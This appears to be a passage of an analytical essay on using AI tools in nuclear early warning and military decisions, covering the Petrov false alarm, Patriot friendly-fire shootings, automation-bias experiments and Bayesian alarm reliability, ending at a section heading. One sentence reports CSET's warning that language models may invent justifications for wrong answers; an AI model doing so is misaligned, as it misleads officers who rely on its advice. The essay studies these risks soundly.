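Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow and a screen lit up with the word "launch". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer who had to check warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Over the next few minutes, the computer reported five American missiles and rated the warning's reliability as "highest".

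Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, worked out what probably caused the false alarm. Soviet designers had made the satellites view American missile fields at a very low angle, through a lot of air, so that the atmosphere would absorb reflected sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds, with little air above them to absorb the light, reflected it straight into the satellite's sensor. The system had entered service that year, so this was probably its first autumn in operation. Petrov told TIME that a six-month investigation had also attributed the alarm to sunlight on clouds.

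Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm, and emphasized different ones in different interviews:

- He believed that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not with five missiles.
- He knew that the satellite system had flaws.
- The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he doubted that this was possible under the circumstances, he said in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013).
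- Other specialists who were watching the American missile forces told him they had seen no launch.
- Ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, had not confirmed the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

These reasons were not conclusive. Radar could detect missiles only well after their launch, so the lack of radar detections in the first few minutes proved little. The argument about five missiles would have been useless if the clouds had produced 500 signals. Petrov put the odds at 50-50. Less than five minutes after the siren, he judged the alarm false and told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He was not certain until 23 minutes after the alarm, when no missiles had landed.

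Petrov may not have been the only barrier to a launch. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, said Soviet leaders would have waited for confirmation from radar anyway.

SIPRI cites Petrov as evidence for the value of human judgment and says that AI cannot yet exercise doubt. This needs some qualification, because a programmer could have written a rule that an attack with only five missiles was suspicious, or that the system should wait for radar. But the programmer would have had to think of the rule in advance, while Petrov thought of his objections during the alarm, even though his instructions told him to decide from the computer's data.

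### Normal accidents and high-reliability organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with two features are bound to have accidents. The first is complex interactions, where parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, where one step follows another quickly, with little chance to stop the process. When a system has both, small faults can combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they result from the system's structure.

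The alarm of June 3, 1980, partly fits the theory. The failure of a cheap chip, a routine line check and the lack of a display for outgoing messages combined in a way nobody had foreseen. SAC's first response was tightly coupled to the warning, because bombers would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. But a nuclear strike required a separate decision by senior leaders, so it was not tightly coupled to the warning, and there was time to discover the error.

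Researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick took a more hopeful view. They studied high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. On an American aircraft carrier, for example, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can stop a landing. The researchers credited these organizations' safety records to leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, and learning from small errors. In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) proposes combining the two theories. Accidents may be inevitable in complex systems, but an organization that investigates minor incidents can prevent some of the disasters that would otherwise follow.

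Both theories have critics. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson doubt that the lessons of high-reliability research are much use for complex, high-risk systems. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2015), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues object that the debate confuses reliability with safety. The 1979 alarm illustrates the difference, because NORAD's communications worked reliably and sent a false attack warning to every command center.

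The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). These forces seemed to support high-reliability theory because they had money, discipline and no accidental nuclear explosions. But Sagan found many near-accidents in the archives, including some that safeguards had triggered. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring made the wrong alarm ring at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights.

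Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of a simulated launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The predicted moment of impact passed without an explosion.

Sagan concluded that normal accident theory fitted the evidence better. Defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that somebody or something stopped each of these errors, as a reliable organization should. Sagan thinks luck also played a part. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation, because officers would have been more likely to believe them.

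The New Jersey case also supports the premise that crises expose hidden failures. The radar normally tracked satellites, and the Air Force had turned it towards Cuba because of the crisis, so its operators were doing an unfamiliar job with an improvised system. Officers who use an AI tool on a new region or question during a crisis would take a similar risk. But the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 did not occur during a direct confrontation, so such failures don't require a crisis.

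### Failures that begin years earlier

Perrow and the high-reliability researchers focused mostly on systems already in use. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that many military accidents have earlier causes, in how armed forces buy and develop software. One of Ding's cases is the USS John S. McCain, a destroyer that collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew steered with touch screens. A sailor accidentally transferred steering to another console, and the helmsman thought the ship had lost steering. Ding warns that an accident at sea could be one of the most likely ways for a war between the United States and China to start.

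Ding's work also raises the question of who failed to foresee an accident. Matt Jaffe had asked for a better altitude display years before the Vincennes shot down an airliner, and NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm. In both cases someone had seen the problem, but the organization had not fixed it.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, blamed the false alarms on faulty procedures and software design, including too few checks on outgoing messages. GAO found no evidence that the way the computers were bought had caused them. It also found that the Pentagon had made NORAD use standard computers that were inadequate for its work, and had split the project among eight contractors and four contract offices. That caused long delays, but GAO did not connect it to the alarms.

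### When engineers can learn from failure

Supporters of AI tools can reply that people also fail unpredictably. No test of the Vincennes's crew would have shown that a petty officer would report a dive while the altitude on his screen was rising. Engineers can also correct a software fault once for every user, while each new officer has to learn from scratch. After the 1983 alarm, for example, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different view of the American missile fields, so that sunlight could not interfere with both views at once.

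Engineers do learn from failures, but the record is mixed. A test tape caused a false alarm in 1962, yet NORAD ran tests on its live system in 1979. Sagan argues that officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician instead of the system's design. Fixing one fault also leaves the others in place, and in 1985 GAO reported that NORAD's false events had not stopped. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) notes that there is still little detailed research on how engineers in high-risk organizations learn from software failures.

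People can learn from a failure only if they know it happened. NORAD knew within minutes that no missiles were coming. But if an AI tool wrongly reports that a rival is preparing to attack, and the government strikes first, people may never discover that the report was false.

The lesson also has to apply to the next version of the system. NORAD used the same computers for years, so a repair remained useful. Under the Pentagon's rule of adopting new AI models within 30 days, staff may still be learning one model's weaknesses when the next arrives with different ones.

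The most important condition for learning from a tool's failures is that the early ones are survivable. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool has 20 hidden flaws and engineers fix each one after it first causes a failure. If each of these failures has a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting a war, the total risk of war is about 0.2 percent. If the chance is 1 in 100, the total risk is about 18 percent, which makes learning from experience too dangerous.

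Nancy Leveson therefore argues in a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) that "unassurable technologies like AI" should be prohibited in nuclear command systems, and that these systems should use as little software as possible where more dependable hardware can do the job. Hardware can fail too, as the chip did in 1980, but the argument for excluding AI is strong where the first failure could start a nuclear war. It is much weaker for a tool that sorts supply requests or translates documents, where mistakes do less harm and are easier to discover.

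Many AI decision-support tools fall between these cases because they influence decisions about war without controlling weapons. Whether their failures are survivable depends largely on whether users have a separate source of information. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognized the false warnings by comparing NORAD's data with the sensors' own readings. A tool that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment could prevent that comparison, unless its designers let users see each source separately.

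## How far people trust the machine's advice

Letting users see each source separately helps only if they look at the sources and are willing to believe them over the tool. People who argue for AI tools assume that users weigh the tools' advice well, while those who argue against them assume that users may miss a failure until it is too late. Researchers can test both assumptions by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

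### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and calibrated trust

Automation bias includes both following a machine's wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. CSET calls these errors of commission and errors of omission. For example, an officer might pass on a tool's false report that a submarine has left port, or miss a real departure because the tool did not flag it. Errors of omission are harder to discover because there is no bad advice for anyone to question.

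Automation bias can occur even when the software is simple and the user is not frightened. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. CSET notes that officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch managers were thieves than that the system was wrong.

Algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice, is the opposite mistake. Calibrated trust avoids both mistakes, but it has to vary with the conditions. If a tool identifies 98 percent of ships correctly in clear weather but only 70 percent in fog, an officer who double-checks half of its reports in all weather probably wastes time on clear days and misses errors on foggy ones. A fixed level of trust can therefore lead the same person to make both mistakes.

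### Why a very accurate tool can hide its errors

The more accurate a tool is, the less often its users find an error when they check it. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 reports, an officer who reviews 20 reports a day will see an error about every 50 days. Checking starts to look like wasted effort, and the officer gets little practice at recognizing mistakes. A two-week crisis could easily pass without an error, but it could also include the first one the officer has ever seen.

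Experiments support this reasoning. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A buyer therefore cannot judge a tool by its accuracy alone. The finding does not make the less accurate tool the better choice, though, because that tool gives people more errors to catch.

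Too many warnings can also stop people from checking. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that often halted with unexplained and usually meaningless error messages. Operators had to press a key to continue, some of them dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, they pressed the key as usual, and one operator unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. Approval also becomes a habit when a tool is very accurate, because its advice is usually right.

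CSET warns that language models may invent justifications for wrong answers, making users more likely to accept bad recommendations. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes healthcare tests in which experts often struggled to recognize the AI's mistakes. The AI made them slightly better at the task when its advice was good and much worse when its advice was bad.

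### An experiment with 9,000 people

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest test in a military setting, a survey of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an airplane in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They practiced on five pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback, and then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more, in which some of the plane's features were partly or completely hidden.

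After answering, participants received advice and could change their answer, except in about one round in nine. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Either source could be described as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, their likelihood of changing an answer depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate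 their understanding of it. In their view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts rely on it about as much as they should.

The rise and fall in how often people changed their answers does not by itself show that beginners are averse to the machine's advice and experts balanced, as Horowitz and Kahn describe them, because a change can be right or wrong. People with the most background in AI changed their answers even less often than beginners. Participants who had done poorly in practice provide better evidence. Among them, those with little background improved their answer only about half the time when they changed it on the AI's advice, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most background. The estimate for experts is uncertain because few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered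 both knowledge questions correctly.

Confidence also mattered. People who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. This is sensible, since people who are bad at a task have more to gain from help. Less sensibly, people with little general trust in AI paid little attention to whether the algorithm had been extensively tested, so evidence that a tool works may not persuade the people who most doubt it.

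The design has an important limitation as a test of calibrated trust. The advice was wrong about half the time, whatever the description said, and participants received no feedback after the practice rounds, so they could not learn how reliable it was. A real tool would be right far more often, and its users would have months to learn how reliable it was.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Future officers might handle such advice better than the public, because they have military training and may one day depend on these tools. Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by comparing the wings and tail with a guide.

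| | West Point cadets | Similar civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77 percent | 52 percent |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9 percent (20) | 9.0 percent (143) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Recorded as rejecting right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4 percent (229) | 45.1 percent (718) |

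The two sets of figures for wrong advice differ almost entirely because they have different denominators. The lower rates divide the errors by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The adjusted rates use only rounds with wrong advice, and they come from a statistical model that allows for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. If exactly half the advice was wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of the 258 rounds where they received it, or 7.8 percent, and the civilians in 143 of 796, or 18.0 percent.

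The adjusted rates are more useful for judging the danger of a faulty tool, because they estimate what happens when the tool is wrong. In those cases, cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one about one time in 12, and civilians did so more than one time in six. The samples are small enough to leave some doubt about the exact size of the gap, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians.

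The figures for rejecting correct advice need more caution. On the same assumption that half the advice was right, the cadets would have rejected correct advice in 229 of 258 rounds (89 percent) and the civilians in 718 of 796 (90 percent). These rates seem implausibly high, probably because the count includes participants who had already answered correctly and kept their answer when the advice agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias.

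The cadets seemed to trust AI more selectively than the civilians did. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested, and whether that source was an AI or a person made no significant difference. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets also knew more about AI. They were more excited about it and more convinced of its benefits, but they worried more about its dangers and had more doubts about its accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

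Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The cadets may also simply have been better at the task. The civilians' practice score of 52 percent was barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. A gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, although five pictures are a rough measure of skill.

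The two surveys were also three years apart, with civilians tested in 2022 and cadets in 2025, and many people began using chatbots in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying planes does not depend on technical knowledge and that the average person still knows little about AI. This is reasonable, but experience with chatbots could have changed how readily people follow a machine. Testing civilians again in 2025 would have shown whether it did.

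Nobody in either group was in danger, and the cadets took part for a little course credit. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to correct an answer after the AI stayed silent. Everyone had to answer before seeing the advice. An officer who sees the tool's answer first may never form a separate opinion, so automation bias could be more common in real use.

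### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The American Patriot missile system shows what can happen when an organization teaches people to trust a machine. Patriot detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on March 23. As the plane began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire in self-defense.

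The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the many causes that the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found. The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria, meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the coded radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The Patriot unit had not loaded the codes for a simpler backup signal. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the unit had no wider picture of the airspace.

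The board also criticized the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly, fire early and "trust the Patriot system". The training covered general threats but not how to recognize false alarms. The crew had followed their rules, but the board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the plane's path changed.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to make sure that someone took a second look before the Patriot fired. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who later led a review of the Patriot's operators, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready.

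This safeguard contributed to the next accident. On April 2, electromagnetic interference apparently caused the system to report an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the units to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only for them to prepare. But the units were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The Patriot missile searched for the ballistic missile but hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

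The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's official account, which differs in part. Two Patriot batteries and the command post each mistook the plane for a missile, and their reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles. Whether or not the officer meant to fire, the agreement between the batteries was misleading. If the same interference or software flaw affected both, the second report added little or no evidence. The same problem arises when two headquarters rely on the same AI model.

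### What the inquiries said about trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board argued that a mostly automatic system made sense against a heavy missile attack but did not suit the war in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while only nine Iraqi missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. With about 60 Patriot units in operation, there may have been millions of chances to misidentify a friendly plane.

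A system can be very accurate and still give unreliable warnings. Patriot shot down only about one friendly plane for every 20,000 missions, but Hawley counts 11 engagements in the war, two of them against friendly planes. So an operator who knew only that the system had classified something as a missile and was about to fire should have expected it to be wrong about one time in five or six. In a crisis before any fighting, the share of false warnings could be even higher, because almost everything a sensor detects is harmless.

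*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". He also saw how hard it was to stay alert on a Patriot shift, which he described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army's inquiry criticized training that consisted of "rote drills" and did little to develop judgment. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

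Hawley traces the problem to the Army's overconfidence in Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of automation in air defense, but the Army then shortened operators' training and used less experienced crews. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in charge at the command post. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had taught them. Central Command said it would not discipline anyone.

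"Automation bias" only partly explains this history. The term usually describes a person who trusts a machine more than its record justifies, but here the excessive trust was part of the training. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that procedures can require people to trust an algorithm too much even if individual officers are not biased. Testing cadets one at a time at a computer cannot detect that danger. The crew that fired on the Tornado also had very little independent information to check the computer against, so even officers who trusted it exactly as much as its record justified might have fired.

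The Patriot crews acted on a wrong classification by the machine, whereas the crew of the Vincennes misreported what their system had measured correctly. More control would have helped the Patriot crews only if they had the time and information to use it. CSET notes that the Army relies on Patriot's automation while the Navy prefers human control of Aegis, and warns that accidents remain possible under the Navy's approach too, especially under stress. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser with Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, Navy investigators blamed a rapid series of mistakes and a longer pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

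Patriot's record also includes successes that a distrustful crew might have missed. Its crews fired at all nine Iraqi missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that this largely took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. The change did no harm because no more missiles came, but it could have led to deaths.

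Hawley reports that in response to the shootings, the Army accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and began teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. But training was not much longer than before, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### How good the reviewer has to be

A more accurate tool can lead to more uncaught errors. Suppose a government produces 20 important assessments during a crisis, and a senior officer reviews each one.

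| | Assessments by people | Assessments by a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an assessment is wrong | 2 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 90 percent | 50 percent |
| Chance of an uncaught error in one assessment | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2 percent | 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.25 percent |
| Chance of at least one uncaught error in 20 | 1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 3.9 percent | 1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent |

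The tool makes only a quarter as many errors, but more of them reach the decision-maker because the reviewer misses five times as large a share. The tool lowers the risk only if the reviewer catches more than 60 percent of its errors, because 0.005 × (1 − c) must be less than 0.002, where c is the share caught.

The experiments do not provide a reliable value for c. Some cadets must have made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice, and so had no reason to change their answers. The adjusted rate of 8.3 percent therefore does not mean that cadets caught nearly 92 percent of wrong advice. If their first answers were right as often as during practice, they ended with the right answer in about 69 percent of the rounds with wrong advice (77 minus 8.3). The same rough calculation gives about 34 percent for the civilians. Real reviewers might do better because they would have more than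 10 seconds, or worse because an error rate of 0.5 percent means only one mistake in 200 assessments, whereas half the advice in the experiment was wrong.

A tool that is accurate enough would not need a good reviewer. With an error rate below 0.2 percent, the tool in this example would beat the reviewed human assessments even if the reviewer caught none of its errors. This is a serious argument for letting people rely on the best tools, but it requires knowing the error rate in a crisis, which ordinary tests may not reveal. It also depends on all errors being equally dangerous and unrelated. One hidden flaw could make several of the 20 assessments wrong in the same way, and a reviewer might take their agreement as confirmation.

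Telling reviewers to be more suspicious can also lead them to reject correct assessments. A reviewer who rejects one correct assessment in ten will discard about two of the 20. If one of those two correctly reported that a rival's troop movement was only an exercise, rejecting it could be as dangerous as accepting a false warning. Hawley and colleagues describe the operator's task as a difficult balance between "blind faith and wholesale mistrust".

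Time pressure makes it harder to check both people's work and a tool's, so the relative risk depends on which check suffers more. In this example, the tool remains safer as long as the share of its errors that the reviewer misses is less than four times the share of people's errors that the reviewer misses. A reviewer can ask a human analyst for the reasons behind a judgment and may know from experience when that analyst tends to be wrong. With a new tool and only a few minutes, the reviewer may have neither advantage.

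## Warning time, false alarms and the pressure to act first

A reviewer with more time has a better chance of catching a wrong assessment. Supporters of AI tools expect them to give reviewers that time by analyzing warnings faster. Critics expect governments to use the time saved to act sooner, because each fears that its rival will.

### The case that AI tools give leaders time

Governments have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and weigh a response, according to AI Frontiers. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that many of a president's options are possible only during part of that window. A president who decides late therefore has fewer options.

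Saving even a few minutes matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive. Warning staff need 8 minutes to detect and assess it, and launch crews need 9 minutes to receive and carry out an order, which leaves the leader 8 minutes to decide. If AI cuts detection and assessment to 4 minutes, the leader has 12 minutes, or 50% more.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives a strong version of this argument, in which faster detection could "buy back time" lost to faster missiles. Leaders could then deliberate instead of relying on quick intuition, and would be less likely to order a hasty strike because of a false warning. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that leaders could use the time to de-escalate.

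More reliable warning could also ease an old dilemma described in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND study that drew on three workshops with specialists in AI and nuclear security. A government that wants to be certain of retaliating has a reason to launch its missiles while an attack is still on its way. But that policy makes a false alarm far more dangerous, so fewer false alarms would make the policy safer.

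However, a faster warning can be less certain. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) presents a mathematical model of when analysts should alert leaders. Analysts have to balance the risk of a false alert against the risk of a missed one, given how much notice the government's plans require. A tool that reports the first satellite signal gives a leader more time but weaker evidence than one that waits for radar.

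The argument also applies mainly to missile warnings. In a crisis that lasts for days, leaders gain more time from the policy they choose than from quick analysis, as Kennedy did by choosing a blockade.

### The case that rivals use up the time

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same.

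Faster weapons and faster planning can make this fear worse. Suppose that striking first would cost a government 40 units of loss, being struck first would cost 100, and peace would cost nothing. The government does better by waiting as long as it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is below 40 percent. Now suppose that AI allows the attacker to destroy much more before the other side can respond, so that being struck first costs 400. The government should then wait only if it thinks the chance is below 10 percent. Its rival faces the same change, which gives both of them a further reason to expect an attack. (All these numbers are invented.)

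Horowitz describes how this fear could spread from conventional to nuclear forces. A government may worry about losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It could then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. It could also authorize field commanders to use nuclear weapons without further orders. Either policy makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but leaves less time to discover a mistake.

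AI in weapons can also shorten the time available for a decision. AI Frontiers argues that boost-glide weapons, which maneuver on the way to their targets, use AI-enabled guidance to avoid sensors, leaving less than ten minutes to decide. That probably overstates the lost time for countries with infrared satellites, which can detect the rocket that launches such a weapon.

Some military writing suggests that armed forces would use the time AI saves to act faster. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, a paper from the US National Defense University, Annett predicts that differences in decision-making ability and speed will be decisive. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, said that AI could give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM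 Boss*. But he also told the Senate in 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". A command can do both only if it speeds up staff work without reducing the time leaders have to decide.

The two arguments partly concern different tasks. Time saved in a warning center gives a leader longer to decide, unless a plan or a weapon imposes an earlier deadline. But when AI speeds up the choice of targets, militaries usually use the extra time to move on to the next target. Neither argument has much direct evidence, and Horowitz acknowledges that AI is too new in nuclear systems for an empirical answer. Military exercises could provide some evidence if researchers recorded how long leaders deliberated with and without the tools.

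In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, considers an application of AI less risky if people have enough time to review the result. Planners who use AI to choose targets can check its suggestions carefully before a conflict, but not during an attack. Lin considers AI's effect on warning unsettled, because it could resolve conflicting signals faster but could also produce more false indications of an attack.

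### Peters's proposal for mapping escalation

Officials can save time in a crisis by working out beforehand how a rival might respond. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) proposes that the Pentagon use AI for this. A model of Chinese decision-making would include profiles of individual leaders, China's assumed goals, each side's forces and what each side has at stake.

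Peters imagines that American planners ask how China would respond if they destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model might give these results:

- a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan
- a 20 percent chance of no response
- a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on the American base in Guam
- a 2 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii

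Commanders would treat this forecast as one input among several. It could encourage restraint, because planners who had expected the conflict to stay conventional would see a 12 percent chance of nuclear retaliation. Peters concludes that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

Lin argues that AI is better suited to tasks with a clear right answer than to judging intent. It would be very hard to show that AI can estimate the risk that an attack will lead to a nuclear response. To tell a 2 percent risk from a 10 percent risk, researchers would need many similar cases. Even in 50 similar attacks, they should expect about one nuclear response if the true risk is 2 percent and five if it is 10 percent. There have been nowhere near 50 comparable cases.

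Geist and Lohn also warn that if a government believes it can predict escalation, it may take provocative steps that uncertainty would have discouraged. A commander willing to accept a 15 percent risk of nuclear war could read the forecast for Hainan as permission to attack.

The proposal is stronger if planners use the model to find reactions they have overlooked and give little weight to the percentages. A list of possible reactions can be useful without accurate percentages, and experts on China can review it in peacetime. Peters does not want AI to speed up the launch decision. He quotes a retired general, John Shanahan, who thinks the risks of significantly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

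### How likely an alarm is to be true

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief using new evidence. After an alarm, the odds that an attack is under way equal the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. That strength is the chance of an alarm during an attack divided by the chance of an alarm without one. As with Patriot, a very accurate system can still give unreliable alarms if real attacks are rare.

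In the following invented example, a system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of 10,000 checks. An attack is under way during 1 of 100,000 checks in calm times and 1 of 1,000 in a crisis. In the last column, the crisis also makes false alarms 100 times as common, so they occur in 1 of 100 checks.

| In 10 million checks | Calm times | Crisis, usual rate of false alarms | Crisis, 100 times the usual rate |
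|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks under way | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True alarms | 99 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 99,900 |
| Chance that an alarm is true | About 9 percent | About 91 percent | About 9 percent |

A leader who does not know that false alarms have become more common will reason correctly from the old rate and still believe that an alarm is 91 percent likely to be true.

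A hundredfold increase is an extreme assumption, but there are good reasons to expect some increase. In a crisis, armed forces move more, rivals have more reason to deceive each other, and operators may use sensors for unfamiliar jobs, as American radar crews did in 1962. AI may add to the problem because crisis data differ from peacetime data, which Messmer considers one of the main obstacles to using AI safely for nuclear decisions.

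Officers might notice the increase, but perhaps not soon enough. If the system made one check an hour, false alarms would become about 100 times as frequent, going from one every 14 months to one every four days. The first would look just like an alarm from a system that was still reliable, and officers would probably start to distrust the system only after two or three.

AI could also improve these figures. If a better tool made false alarms ten times rarer in all conditions, about 50 percent of alarms would be true, both in calm times and in the crisis with extra false alarms. That would be much better than 9 percent, but an alarm would still be a poor basis for launching nuclear weapons.

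A second, independent source would help more. Suppose an alarm in the worse crisis leaves a 9 percent chance of an attack, and another system with the same error rates then checks independently. If it also gives an alarm, the chance of an attack rises to about 91 percent, and if it does not, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. A few extra minutes are most valuable when they allow such a check.

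Lin argues that an AI tool combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because realistic test data would include everything sensors should show in an attack. But the satellites and radars had detected nothing, so a tool that received their data directly could have flagged the contradiction.

### Why secure forces allow a leader to wait

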